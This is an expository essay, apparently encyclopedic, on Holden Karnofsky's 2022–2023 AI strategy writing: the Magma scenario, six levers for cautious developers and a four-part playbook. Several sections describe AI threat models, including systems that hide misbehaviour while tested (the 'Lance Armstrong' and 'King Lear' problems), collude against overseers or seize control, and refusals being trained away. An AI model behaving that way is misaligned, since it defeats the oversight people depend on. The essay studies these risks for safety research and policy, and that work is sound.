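- Set up legal arrangements for sharing information with trusted parties, including competitors, without making it public.
- Limit who learns about exciting new capabilities, since publicity could attract incautious developers.
- Get to know rivals and governments well enough to know whom to approach if transformative AI seems close.
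- Develop AI that repairs security holes, reports unintended behaviour by other AI systems or helps with alignment research.
- Demonstrate unintended behaviour early, for example by training an AI on "underhanded C", computer code that looks innocent but secretly does something harmful.
- Design AI to resist misuse, and work out which activities are too dangerous for it to help with.

An AI researcher had suggested to Karnofsky in conversation that training an AI to refuse dangerous requests could be fairly easy, but that other people could train the refusals away. He wondered whether developers could design an AI that is very expensive to retrain in this way. Until they can, refusals will offer little protection against misuse once someone has stolen the weights.

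Karnofsky also thought testing was extremely important and easy to get wrong. The outlook is much better if Magma's AI passes its main safety tests the first time. If it fails and Magma retrains it until it passes, the retraining may have made the AI safe or only taught it to pass the tests.

Karnofsky worried throughout about commercial pressure. Companies racing to release the most impressive products could end up with AI that is safe enough to sell but ultimately catastrophic. If some spend little on safety, others will find it harder to spend a lot without falling behind. He wanted careful developers to have the most advanced AI and enough time to make it safe, and he opposed actions that would increase the number of incautious developers or give them more resources. A careful company therefore has to stay near the front while spending heavily on work that does not directly help it compete.

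Karnofsky thought that the effort companies were willing to put into safety methods they already had could be crucial. He contrasted his picture with what he saw as a fairly common view, that alignment is a purely technical problem that independent researchers could solve. Suppose two companies know the same safety method, and one spends six months applying and testing it while the other releases its AI at once. Even if independent researchers had supplied the method, they could not have made the second company take the time to use it.

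How strong this argument is depends on how hard alignment is. If no available method works, six months of careful testing may reveal the problem but will not solve it. If researchers find a method so cheap and reliable that every developer adopts it, a company's patience matters much less. Karnofsky's argument is strongest between these extremes, where safety is achievable but takes time and money that a company may prefer to spend elsewhere.

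He also rejected the view that companies should push ahead with exciting AI applications and release them as widely as possible. Although Phase 2 relies on wide release, Magma must first have good reason to think its AI is safe.

### Whether real companies would behave like Magma

Karnofsky assumed that Magma and IAIA both do what they can to achieve a good future for humanity, and that each believes this of the other. He called this a "relatively rosy setup" and defended it as a way to bring out as many strategies as possible. If the two did not trust each other, Magma might have to use only measures that did not need IAIA's cooperation, and IAIA might treat Magma as an opponent.

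Much of the plan would be at risk without that trust. Magma could still work on alignment, protect its weights and sell security products. But a company that feared a leak would not want to show IAIA its most valuable research, and could refuse if IAIA was a nonprofit. IAIA would have reason to suspect safety evidence from a company with a product to sell. Their selective sharing would also be much harder to defend in public, because an agreement by leading companies to keep information from smaller rivals can look like an attempt to protect their market. Another commenter doubted that the world was competent enough to monitor AI globally, or even to get around its own antitrust laws so that companies could agree not to race.

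A company may also mistakenly believe that it is Magma. One reader of Karnofsky's later writing feared that every AI company would see itself as the careful one and use this to justify more work on making AI powerful. The reader also asked how such a company would know when to stop and move its resources into safety. Karnofsky partly avoids the question by assuming that Magma already has good reason to believe that transformative AI is less than a year away. Before a real company had a product that it badly wanted to release, it would need to agree on what would make it stop.

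*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* drew only two comments on the forum LessWrong. A reader who linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum called it one of the best posts on the Alignment Forum, but nobody commented on the link.

One LessWrong commenter questioned what causes companies to race. A company might race because it believes it would use great power better than its rivals, but the commenter doubted that OpenAI or DeepMind knew what it would do with such power in the long run, let alone believed its own plans were better. The other motives seemed to the commenter more psychological than strategic, so fairly small incentives might be enough to overcome them, which would be encouraging for Karnofsky's deals. The commenter added that a company that does not believe safety is a problem will not slow down for it, and that a promise that rivals will also slow down gives it no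 reason to change its mind.

The other LessWrong comment was that, before transformative AI arrives, people with bad intentions might use weaker but still powerful AI to gain control over society, and might interfere with companies trying to build aligned AI. If so, misuse could become urgent well before Phase 3, and Magma might need protection from powerful people as well as from thieves and rivals.

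In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky strongly rejected the common idea that all AI developers wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. The deals in his 2022 scenario work best for companies that do want to slow down but feel forced to race, because each could slow down once it trusted the others to do the same. A company that wants to go fast would need another reason to sign, such as a share in Magma's profits or pressure from a government.

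## December 2022: six levers for cautious actors

Karnofsky wrote *Racing through a minefield* for the general readers of Cold Takes. He left out Magma, the monitoring agency and the three phases of the September scenario, and kept six things that careful companies and governments could do. TYPE III AUDIO, a site with recordings of articles, includes the post among the readings for a course on AI governance.

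### Containing incautious actors

A race is so dangerous because developers could find it hard to tell whether their AI is misaligned, which is one of Karnofsky's three starting assumptions. A developer that stands to gain enormous wealth and power can easily read ambiguous evidence about its own AI as good news. Karnofsky expected many people to want to rush ahead, some perhaps while believing that this was risky for the world.

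In Karnofsky's minefield analogy, a single mine can endanger all the racers, so even a careful racer can die because of someone else's mistake.

Karnofsky's basic hope was that cautious actors would together be strong enough, at any given time, to "contain" the incautious ones, by stopping the release of misaligned AI or by stopping AI already released from causing a catastrophe. They might need powerful AI to do this, so he did not simply ask cautious companies to give up AI development. If they all did, the most powerful systems would probably belong to people who did not worry about misalignment.

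This argument supports careful companies as a group continuing to build AI, but it does not show that the world needs another one. If three careful companies are already well ahead of everyone else, a fourth adds little to their combined strength and may make the other three hurry. Karnofsky's division of everyone into cautious and incautious is also a simplification, because a company might protect its weights well and still release its AI too soon.

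### Alignment

Karnofsky compared alignment to charting a safe path through a minefield. A reader, Ted Sanders, suggested this comparison to replace "removing mines from the minefield". It fits better because a company that aligns its own AI doesn't stop others from building misaligned AI.

He had described three main approaches in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, using an analogy from Ajeya Cotra. In the analogy, an eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest and others manipulative, and the child can judge them only by interviews and work trials.

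The child would do much better with the power to read minds. Karnofsky called the AI equivalent "digital neuroscience", which means examining an AI's internal workings to tell whether it is deceiving people or pursuing an aim nobody intended. He put the chance of basic success at about 50% if transformative AI was less than ten years away, and at least that high if it was several decades away. He disclosed that Anthropic, his wife's company, employed prominent researchers in the field. One danger is that developers who reject every AI with suspicious internals will end up with one whose internals only look safe. Karnofsky thought it would be quite a bit harder for an AI to make its internals look safe than to behave deceptively.

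The child could also limit what the new manager knows or has the authority to do. Karnofsky's example of a limited AI was one that writes the code a particular person would write, instead of whatever code best achieves a goal. An AI that imitates a person has less room to use surprising methods or pursue ambitious aims. He guessed that AI without such limits would eventually be more powerful, so this approach depends on developers sticking with limited AI until they can make the more powerful kind safe.

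Developers could also have AI systems assess one another. They might train one AI solely to find and repair security holes, so that it gains more by revealing a hole than by saving it for later. But AI systems might collude against the people they are supposed to protect, or argue about each other's honesty in terms too difficult for people to judge. Karnofsky could not say how these hopes and difficulties balanced out. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

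### Safe enough to sell

Companies have a commercial reason to do some of this work, since few customers will pay for an AI that insults them. Karnofsky worried that making AI safe enough to sell could take much less effort, and a different kind of effort, than making it robustly safe, with no hidden risk of a global catastrophe.

He illustrated the difference in a later Cold Takes post, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. At first, companies use AI for customer service. It gives false information about products, tells some customers how to do illegal things and offends others. The companies penalise these answers in training until they become rare, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety. Later, far more capable AI systems told to make money start stealing it from other people's bank accounts. The companies again penalise the behaviour in training, and known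 incidents become rarer. In an imagined argument between two colleagues, one points to a chart showing incidents becoming rarer as the AI becomes more powerful, and the other replies that the AI may just be getting better at hiding them.

Karnofsky called this the Lance Armstrong problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while he ran a sophisticated doping operation. The King Lear problem is different because it remains even if the AI really behaves well in all its tests. In Shakespeare's play, two of Lear's daughters flatter him while he is deciding who will inherit his kingdom, then show their contempt once they have power over him. An AI might similarly behave well as long as people can modify it or shut it down, then behave differently when it has a real opportunity to take control.

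Running more ordinary tests does not help with this, because people are in control in all of them, and a company most needs to know how the AI would behave when they are not. Karnofsky wished that AI safety were more like car safety, where a test crash is a good guide to a real one, and a fault that gets through usually leads, at worst, to a handful of accidents and a recall. He also cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which is closer to the problem with AI because the cars' software detected official tests and cut emissions only during them.

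An AI that behaves well might just be waiting for a chance to disempower people, so a sceptic could object that the danger is impossible to disprove. Karnofsky thought some evidence could still be useful. If researchers could reliably tell when an AI was being deceptive, they could ask it whether it would take such a chance. They might also simulate these opportunities and train the AI to turn them down. A company can sell a customer service AI without either method, so it has little commercial reason to pay for the research.

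### Threat assessment

Karnofsky thought that watching AI products for bad behaviour might not reveal the dangers that worried him. He suggested that developers build AI systems to audit other AI systems, and deliberately train some to show dangerous behaviour without making them too dangerous. In a footnote, he proposed altering an AI's internal state so that it seems to have an opportunity to take over the world, then seeing whether it tries.

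In 2022, AI systems could not yet deceive and manipulate their supervisors in the way Karnofsky feared, so researchers had little to test. He called this the lab mice problem, because studying those systems was like studying human medicine with only mice. He expected the problem to be temporary, but by the time researchers could study systems closer to human ability, companies might already be making huge numbers of copies and using them for everything.

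Threat assessment could produce evidence of great danger, which could persuade other developers to slow down. It could also produce evidence that the danger was small, which would let cautious developers move ahead more decisively, and Karnofsky liked the idea of such developers leading the way. Even people who doubt that misalignment is a serious risk have a reason to support this work, since good evidence might prove them right.

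A company that pays to look for dangers in its own AI gets only a small part of the benefit. If it finds one, it may have to delay a product, while its rivals learn from the discovery for free. If customers never ask about the danger, its cheapest option is not to look.

### Avoiding races

Karnofsky imagined two companies that are both close to building very powerful AI. Company A wants to move slowly, but worries that Company B will get there first and be less careful. Company B has the same worry about Company A. Each company's haste gives the other more reason to hurry. He thought the kind of deal he had suggested for Magma might get them out of this race. Two countries with national AI projects could be in the same position.

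In Karnofsky's example, Company A would rather go slowly if it could be sure that Company B would too, so neither has a reason to cheat on a deal it trusts. The companies mainly need a way to check on each other. People often call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, but Karnofsky's example is more hopeful, because in a prisoner's dilemma each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

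Inspections would not help with the developers Karnofsky later described to Wiblin, who do not want to slow down. If Company B is one of them, an inspection will only confirm Company A's fears.

Markets do not produce such deals by themselves, and antitrust law may hinder them. It exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so Karnofsky warned that companies would have to design any cooperation carefully. One reader suggested that leading developers could own shares in one another, as Toyota and Subaru do, but a competition authority might object for the same reason.

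### Selective information sharing

Karnofsky wanted to keep incautious actors from catching up, so he divided information according to who should have it.

| Information | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the dangers of AI, and safety methods that have worked | As many people as possible | The dangers may not be obvious, and other developers can use the methods |
| Demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous AI is | Selected people | They may encourage caution, but they may also encourage rivals to race |
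| Model weights, and anything else that would let a hacker release the AI | Nobody outside the developer | A thief could be much less cautious than the developer |

News of an impressive ability can speed up rivals even if the developer keeps its methods secret, because they learn which abilities are worth aiming for.

The weights are even more sensitive, because they save a thief the cost of training. Karnofsky pointed out that the training code may be fairly simple and not very valuable on its own. Suppose a careful company is two years ahead and plans to spend one of those years on safety. If an incautious rival steals the weights, the company immediately loses its lead, including the year it had set aside for safety.

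Most companies will pay for reasonable protection against ordinary hackers. Protecting against a government's cyberwarfare programme could be extremely difficult, and Karnofsky doubted that commercial incentives would make companies pay for it. If a foreign government copies a company's model weights, the company still has the originals and can keep selling its product. The theft harms the company, but much of the danger falls on other people.

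Some of these decisions would be hard, as they were for Magma. Demonstrating that an AI can manipulate its supervisors might give a government its best evidence for acting, but it might also be the best way to advertise the AI. The company has to decide which effect will be larger, and it has a commercial interest in the answer because impressive results attract customers and embarrassing ones drive them away. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell a careful company from one that only claims to be careful.

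### Global monitoring

Ideally, cautious actors would find out about every project that was building dangerous AI and be able to stop it. Karnofsky described one way to get there, which begins with voluntary promises and ends with governments enforcing them:

1. Researchers develop reasonable tests for whether an AI might be dangerous.
2. The leading companies commit themselves not to build or release an AI that is dangerous according to those tests.
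3. Newer companies feel pressure to do the same, because refusing puts off potential employees and investors.
4. Governments put similar principles into regulations and enforceable treaties.
5. Governments watch for dangerous projects, including projects in other countries.

His example of such a commitment was Google's 2018 statement that it would not design or deploy AI for weapons. He argued that once a company has made such a promise, people inside it who want to act differently find it hard to prevail.

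Google removed the promise on 4 February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the news agency to a blog post that did not mention the old promises, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025).

This is only one case, and the promise lasted more than six years and had nothing to do with misaligned AI. But it shows that a company can withdraw a promise instead of breaking it. Voluntary commitments may last long enough to be useful, but someone has to turn them into law before the companies change their minds.

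For the final step, Karnofsky compared AI to nuclear weapons. The United States looks for signs that other countries are developing nuclear weapons without asking those countries' permission, and it could similarly monitor AI projects that use huge amounts of computing power and have not volunteered information about their safety practices. As in the September scenario, governments might have to take drastic action, possibly with limited information, if someone seemed about to release dangerous AI.

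The risk of a mistake in monitoring is considerable, because a data centre training a dangerous AI can look much like one doing ordinary work, and a government with its own AI project has a motive to call its rival's project dangerous. Karnofsky still thought that a reliable monitoring system could remove most of the threat, and that a partial one could buy time.

The reader who doubted that the world was competent enough to monitor AI also asked Karnofsky whether improving institutions more generally would help, for example through prediction markets or better voting systems. He replied that powerful AI might arrive before such reforms had any effect, and that the long-run effects of any given reform were very hard to predict. He preferred to work out which specific measures would reduce the biggest risks, and then look for institutional changes that would help people evaluate and act on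 those measures.

### Defensive deployment

Much of Karnofsky's advice was about waiting, but defensive deployment also requires a company to move quickly once it is confident that a powerful AI is safe, because the AI protects no one while the company delays. The AI would protect people as in Phase 2 of the September scenario, through wide use and the repair of security holes.

Companies already have enough financial incentive to release products quickly. They are much less likely to have a financial incentive to wait until an AI is robustly safe, or to protect people who are not their customers.

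Karnofsky thought that safe AI could also strengthen the other five levers, which already depend on one another.

| Lever | How it depends on the others | How safe AI could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Needs time, which developers lose if they race or if someone steals their weights | Does safety research and finds more robust methods |
| Threat assessment | Needs some of the same methods as alignment, such as digital neuroscience | Produces evidence and detailed demonstrations of how AI could do harm |
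| Avoiding races | Needs evidence of danger, so that rivals see a reason to slow down | Checks each project for signs of risk and passes on only what the others need to know |
| Selective information sharing | Needs threat assessment to show which information is dangerous | Repairs security holes and explains the risks more clearly |
| Global monitoring | Needs good tests, and governments that believe the danger is real | Watches for dangerous projects around the world and perhaps interferes with them |
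| Defensive deployment | Needs alignment to make the AI safe and threat assessment to show that it is | Makes it possible to build the next, more capable safe AI |

Almost none of the help in the last column is available until someone has AI that is both powerful and safe. Until then, people have to do most of this work themselves, when they may understand the danger least. A safe AI that can do alignment research may also be able to research ways to make AI more powerful. In his post on alignment, Karnofsky noted that having such an AI would not be enough unless the leading developers used it for safety first.

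### If safety costs only 10% more

The other levers matter even if alignment is easy. Karnofsky's example was an AI that takes only about 10% more effort to make safe, which sounds like extra work most developers would gladly do.

Karnofsky did not quantify the remaining danger, but a simple calculation shows why he still worried. If each of ten projects independently has a 10% chance of skipping the extra effort, the chance that none skips it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one skips it is therefore about 65%, even though each project is very likely to be careful.

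| Number of projects | Chance that at least one skips the extra effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

To bring the figure for ten projects down to 5%, each project's chance of skipping the effort would have to be about 0.5%. It is very hard to make every developer that reliable by persuasion alone.

Independence means that knowing one project's choice doesn't help you predict the others'. Real developers watch one another, follow the same laws and hire from the same group of people. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance that at least one skipped the effort would be only 10%, but whenever one skipped it, all ten would, leaving no careful developers to contain them. Competition could also raise the 10% if one company's decision to save time puts pressure on the rest.

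But skipping the effort doesn't have to end in catastrophe. Suppose cautious actors contain each careless project 80% of the time. Each of the ten projects then has only a 2% chance of being both careless and uncontained, and the chance that at least one is falls from 65% to about 18%. In this example, the other levers greatly reduce the danger without making anyone's AI easier to align.

Alignment research can help here too, by reducing the extra effort that safety requires. A project that would skip safety measures if they took 10% more effort might adopt them if they took only 1% more. This extra burden has come to be known as a "safety tax", and 80,000 Hours asked Karnofsky in 2025 how Anthropic could compete while bearing it.

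### When to release an AI

Karnofsky's rule, given in a footnote, is to release an AI when the inaction risk is greater than the action risk. He set no fixed level of confidence for release, because the level needed depends on how dangerous other people's AI is and how soon they will release it.

The rule can justify releasing a very dangerous AI. If a company's AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival is certain to release one with a 60% chance, releasing first could look like the responsible thing to do. This holds only if the first release prevents the second, because otherwise the world faces both dangers.

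Developers who trust their own AI more than other people's will also apply the rule badly, even if everyone is sincere. Suppose two companies have AI systems that each carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. Each company puts the risk from its own AI at 10% and the risk from the other's at 30%. Both conclude that the world would be safer if they released first, so both hurry and lose time they could have used to make their AI safer. The money they could make will also push each company's leaders to hurry.

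When asked how companies would know when to pause, Karnofsky said that people who think constantly about the risks should in theory be able to make a reasonable decision, but that in practice there was a lot of work to do to make a pause more likely. He mentioned safety standards and the measures in his February 2023 Cold Takes post, *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*.

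### What AI projects could start at once

Karnofsky thought the most helpful actions might be unusual, and some unprecedented, so it would matter a great deal whether company and government leaders understood the risks and were prepared to act on them. In December 2022 he thought the world was very far from that point. He wanted AI projects to start practising while the stakes were still fairly low.

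They could practise deciding what to publish. A project could set up an internal process for judging each piece of research, instead of publishing everything like a university or publishing nothing for fear of competitors. He expected early attempts to be clumsy and often wrong, which is a good reason to start before a mistake could be disastrous. He also wanted companies to try ways of avoiding races, and to assess threats even if their current AI seemed harmless. They should be able to say how sure they were that it was harmless, and how they knew.

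Karnofsky repeated his September advice to build AI that repairs security holes and helps with safety research, though a company may have to delay more profitable products to do so.

Finally, he wanted companies to have governance that could make hard decisions for the good of humanity at the expense of profit. He warned that shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable AI, even if the AI carried a risk of global catastrophe. American courts usually give directors wide freedom in business decisions, so such a lawsuit might well fail. It is harder to dismiss his other concern, that the people who make the final decision may think mainly about their duties to shareholders or may not know how much is at stake. They might then release the AI even without the threat of a lawsuit.

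Karnofsky was excited about companies that invested heavily in governance structures, and in executives and board members who could make such decisions well. He was right to include the people, because a board with the legal power to stop a release is of little use if its members trust the company's own tests, or expect staff and investors to leave for a rival as soon as they say no.

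## 2023: how much weight alignment received

Karnofsky included alignment among the six levers of December 2022 but did not say how much of the available effort it deserved. His 2023 writing gives a better idea, but in it he answers two separate questions: which AI risk is most serious, and which lever most needs more people and money. Someone who fears misaligned AI most might still do the most good as a security engineer, because a thief who copies an AI can also remove the training that made it safe.

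### Six issues for society

In his January 2023 overview on Cold Takes, Karnofsky included only issues on which people's choices around the arrival of transformative AI could make the future dramatically and lastingly different. He chose them partly by considering a view he disagreed with, that AI will simply bring the same future sooner. Anyone who believes this can keep working towards a better world in the ordinary way and deal with problems as they arise.

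| Issue | What could have lasting effects | Closest levers on the December 2022 list |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | AI systems with aims of their own take control from people | All six |
| Power imbalances | One country or group gains overwhelming power, or dangerous abilities spread too widely | Avoiding races and selective information sharing, in part |
| Early applications | People first use advanced AI for manipulation, or for education and finding the truth | Defensive deployment, in part |
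| New life forms | Societies decide what rights AI systems and digital people have | None |
| Persistent policies and norms | The values and laws in place when AI arrives survive rapid change | None |
| Speed of development | Science and technology advance faster than society can adapt | Avoiding races and global monitoring |

Karnofsky noted that a few smallish European states once took over much of the world, as an example of how large a power imbalance could become. He again suggested that rivals might agree in advance to share territory and resources, but he did not know what the agreement would look like or whether anyone could enforce it. He also worried about the opposite problem, and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which advances in home biology kits let anyone with basic training kill millions of people.

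New life forms raise questions that existing laws do not cover. If someone can copy a digital person a billion times and each copy has a vote, a country would have to restrict either copying or voting. Someone might also create billions of AI systems designed to promote communism or libertarianism. Karnofsky thought early decisions on these questions could last, so it might be important to settle on good principles before these beings start to multiply.

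Norms could last because people's values may change more slowly than their technology. A society's treatment of animals when transformative AI arrives, good or bad, might persist through centuries' worth of progress. Karnofsky also considered whether governments should introduce a universal basic income before AI causes mass unemployment. He was not convinced, partly because he could not see why this would be easier now than after people had lost their jobs. It might be easier now because workers can strike, while people whose labour nobody needs have less to bargain with.

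He wished more people were thinking about these matters, but he doubted that anyone could yet choose a goal for them that would hold up in a radically different world. That doubt is a good reason not to campaign for a particular law on the rights of digital people, but a weaker reason to leave the subject off a list of levers, since research does not require a settled goal. His 2021 list had included research on open questions for this kind of case.

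### Why misaligned AI came first

Karnofsky gave several reasons for concentrating on misaligned AI. He thought it was likely unless developers took specific steps to prevent it, and that those steps would be difficult. If AI systems took over, he thought the other five issues would seem irrelevant. He also believed that people underrated the risk, and he saw real hope of avoiding a takeover, which he expected to grow as more people understood the danger.

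The last two reasons concern where extra effort would help rather than how bad the outcome would be, so even Karnofsky's ranking of risks depends partly on what people can do about them. He would have had less reason to put misalignment first if everyone had already understood it or if nothing could be done about it.

Karnofsky was most confident that it would be bad for AI systems to defeat humanity and good for "good decision-makers" to make the key decisions. These broad ideas correspond to the caution and competition frames of 2021. The second is difficult to apply because good decision-makers are hard to identify. Karnofsky had seen rival people or companies each claim to be helping the world by trying to build transformative AI before the other. We can also infer little from how people behave today about what they would do with enormous power.

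The best test Karnofsky could suggest on Cold Takes was whether a company would hurt its own chances of leading in order to reduce everyone's risk. He compared it to the judgment of Solomon, in which the real mother gives up her baby rather than let the king cut it in half. The test is informative only when caution would set the company back, so delaying a product with little demand doesn't show much. By the time a company faces a delay that would seriously set it back, it may be too late to choose a different leader.

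Choosing a country is easier in one respect, because Karnofsky thought non-authoritarian countries were arguably clearly better than authoritarian ones. He still worried that telling American policymakers how important AI was could set off a race between national projects. Some other governments might find it easier than the United States to raise huge sums quickly, so trying to help America lead could have the opposite effect.

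Putting misalignment first also relies on a guess about what happens if people avoid it. Karnofsky thought life was more likely to get better than worse in the long run, though he was very far from confident. Life had improved over the last couple of centuries, and with advanced enough technology it might cost very little to give everyone a good life. But one person or a small group might come to rule the world, or competition might favour organisations that give up everything except the pursuit of more resources. Someone who thought those dangers more likely than he did would have reason to rank power imbalances higher.

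In a July 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky called misalignment "not the only thing, but the number one thing". He said he would still work on AI full-time even if he knew that every AI would do exactly what people wanted, because a bad leader could gain enormous power and societies might mistreat digital minds. He also thought it unclear whether misaligned AI would kill everyone, since AI systems spreading through the galaxy could leave people one planet and give up very little.

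### A playbook instead of a plan

In June, Karnofsky turned from describing risks to discussing ways to reduce them. People had asked him for a plan, and he offered a playbook instead. He used "plan" to mean something people need when they will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several difficult things. For example, someone who wants to start a company needs a plan, because no company will appear if they do nothing.

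Karnofsky saw a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people working on the problem achieved nothing surprising, and therefore looked for ways to improve the odds. His favourite measures help roughly in proportion to how well they succeed, and are still useful if other people neglect everything else. People could try several of them and do more of whatever worked.

| Category | What a small gain could do | What a large success could do, even if the other categories went badly |
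|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Make training more accurate, which might be enough to align the first AI systems of roughly human ability | Provide a cheap method that works even on AI far more capable than people, so that aligned AI heavily outnumbers misaligned AI |
| Standards and monitoring | Make it more costly for leading companies to release AI they cannot show to be safe | Lead governments to enforce strict rules worldwide, slowing everyone down and increasing investment in alignment |
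| A successful, careful AI company | Pay for safety research, set an example for other companies and give safety-minded people experience | Gain a lead of several months and use its AI for alignment research and threat assessment |
| Information security | Make it difficult and unreliable for a government to steal a powerful AI | Very little, except perhaps a computer system secure enough to contain misaligned AI more capable than people |

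There is almost no case for security bringing a large success, because it protects an AI without making it safe. Even if nobody could steal a dangerous AI, its developer could still release it. The table includes one exception, which Karnofsky considered somewhat far-fetched.

He thought modest progress in alignment could matter, and gave examples. Better training might leave an AI few opportunities to earn rewards by deceiving people. Researchers might also make tests so realistic that an AI of roughly human ability could not tell whether a chance to take over was fake. And any methods they had developed would give future AI researchers, possibly huge numbers of them, something to build on.

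A single discovery could help the other levers too. In one of Karnofsky's examples, developers train away an AI's early misbehaviour until it seems extremely well behaved. Researchers then examine its internal workings and find that it has been checking every situation for a chance to misbehave in secret. That finding would be strong evidence for anyone trying to persuade companies to accept safety standards.

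Karnofsky discussed three reasons people give for expecting alignment to be very hard. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors before they have any aligned AI to help them. It might be hard to build even a roughly human-level AI without ambitious aims of its own. A few misaligned systems might also be able to cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them.

He found each of these plausible, but not likely enough to assume. A person who agrees can still expect at least one of them to be true. If each independently had a 40% chance, the chance that at least one was true would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. This is not an estimate of the danger, because the three are probably related and none makes catastrophe certain. But rejecting each reason separately does not show that alignment will probably be manageable.

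### Whether one lever can succeed alone

Karnofsky's boldest claim, in the right-hand column of the table, is that a large enough success in any of the first three categories could put the world in a very good position by itself. For alignment research, whether this is true depends on what developers do with the results. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which alignment work makes an AI safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to be good for society.

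Suppose a company would never release an AI with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and alignment research reduces the chance to 10%. If the company then releases it, the research has added a 10% risk that the world would have avoided without it, unless someone else was about to release something worse. The cheap, reliable method in Karnofsky's table would get developers past this problem. Smaller gains might make an AI safe enough for a company to release but still dangerous, so they are safest when the company also has standards for when to wait.

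Alignment research also does not prevent misuse, which *Safeguarding the Safeguards* calls the "bad principal problem". Of the four categories, security does the most to stop a dictator from stealing an obedient AI, but it cannot stop a dictator from building one.

Standards also need help from other measures. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose conversations with Karnofsky influenced the playbook, made this point in a comment that Karnofsky quoted and called reasonable. He assumed that a developer's effective computing power, which includes the benefit of better algorithms, grows at least fourfold each year. A developer with one-sixteenth of the leaders' resources could then build something as dangerous as theirs within two years, since 4² is 16. Cutting its share to one sixty-fourth would delay it by only one more year.

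Countries that reject genetically modified crops can keep doing so for decades even if others grow them, but a country that restricts AI may gain only a few months or years before someone elsewhere builds the dangerous system. Shulman thought the delay was worthwhile because researchers might use it to make alignment work, or learn to read what an AI is thinking. By his reasoning, standards are worth much more if someone is also doing alignment research.

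### From six levers to four

| December 2022 lever | Place in the June 2023 playbook |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Alignment research |
| Threat assessment | No separate entry; included in alignment research and in the tests that standards need |
| Avoiding races | No separate entry; Karnofsky told a commenter that standards were the main way he saw to reduce racing |
| Selective information sharing | Narrowed to protecting AI systems from theft, under information security |
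| Global monitoring | Standards and monitoring |
| Defensive deployment | No separate entry; still part of his general picture of success |
| No equivalent | A successful, careful AI company |

Defensive deployment does not fit the playbook well, because a company must build safe AI before it can use it to protect people. The advice about what to publish also disappeared, although a company with perfect security can still help a reckless rival by publishing research the rival can use.

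The biggest change was a new entry in June 2023, in which Karnofsky suggested helping a careful company succeed. His December 2022 advice was for companies that were already careful. In 2021 he had associated helping such a company with the competition frame, and he now called it the trickiest entry and the one with the greatest potential for harm.

Alignment went from one of six entries to one of four, and came to include much of threat assessment. But counting entries is a poor way to measure alignment's importance, because Karnofsky could have put tests for dangerous abilities under either alignment or standards without changing how many people should work on them.

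### Which lever most needed more work

Karnofsky had views about which of the four categories most needed attention, but he thought most people could reasonably choose between them by personal fit. If good work on alignment were twice as valuable as good work on security, an engineer who would get three times as much done in security as in alignment should still choose security.

This advice is sensible for individuals but little use to a funder, whose money can go equally well to alignment or security. It can also preserve an imbalance. If the people who worry about AI are mostly mathematicians and programmers who enjoy research, most of them will find that alignment research suits them, and the security jobs will stay unfilled.

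Karnofsky wrote in the playbook that people concerned with existential risk were giving little emphasis to standards and monitoring or to information security, two of the playbook's four categories. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said that the least was happening on standards, and that effective altruists had perhaps made a mistake by not emphasising security more.

He then imagined that they had spent the previous ten years talking about how to stop thieves from stealing powerful AI. In that world, they would have filled the leading companies' security teams, and only a few would have worked on alignment. Karnofsky was not sure whether this would be better or worse than the real world, though he thought a more balanced world would probably be better than the real one. His uncertainty suggests that he did not see alignment as by far the most important factor.

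Karnofsky thought threat assessment was the work most in need of more people, though it was in neither of the neglected categories. He especially wanted more people on his earlier idea of training AI to show dangerous behaviour on purpose. Researchers could then find out which alignment methods worked on an AI that secretly tried to harm people but was too weak to succeed.

Karnofsky said that this could count as alignment research or not. In his view, misalignment is the greatest risk either way, but alignment is the kind of work that most needs more effort only if this is included.

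Karnofsky was also less excited about the alignment research that companies need to do anyway to sell their products. He wanted people to do the work that companies had no commercial reason to fund, whether abstract theory or patiently correcting faults in existing systems.

### Whether the odds are good enough

A playbook makes little sense to someone who thinks humanity is almost certain to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who holds that view, had suggested in "Death with Dignity" that people who expect to lose should try to make the attempt more dignified, as a practical way to raise their slim chance of survival. Karnofsky replied with "Success without dignity", which describes a scenario where people handle AI badly and survive largely through luck.

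Karnofsky explained the story to Wiblin and Harris. A company trains AI systems of roughly human ability by approving or disapproving of what they do. The systems may learn to do what people intended, or they may learn to seek power but cooperate for now because they are too weak to take over. Either way, the company can use them. They are more likely to learn what people intended if the company is careful not to reward them for cheating and has some of them check the others.

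The company then uses huge numbers of these systems much as Magma uses its safe AI in Phase 2. In a few months, the systems do the equivalent of thousands of years of alignment research. Safe AI ends up outnumbering dangerous AI, the way law-abiding people outnumber criminals. Wiblin pointed out that this plan means asking AI nobody trusts to make itself trustworthy. Karnofsky agreed that there was a lot to hate about the idea, but thought it could work.

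In the post itself, he put the chance of avoiding a takeover in such an undignified future at more than 10%. He relied heavily on what Shulman and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had told him, and said he was not an AI expert. He wanted to show that success does not require a miracle, which would make ordinary improvements worthwhile.

The table below shows the effect of a measure that raises the odds of success by 50%, for example from 2:1 to 3:1.

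| Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 |

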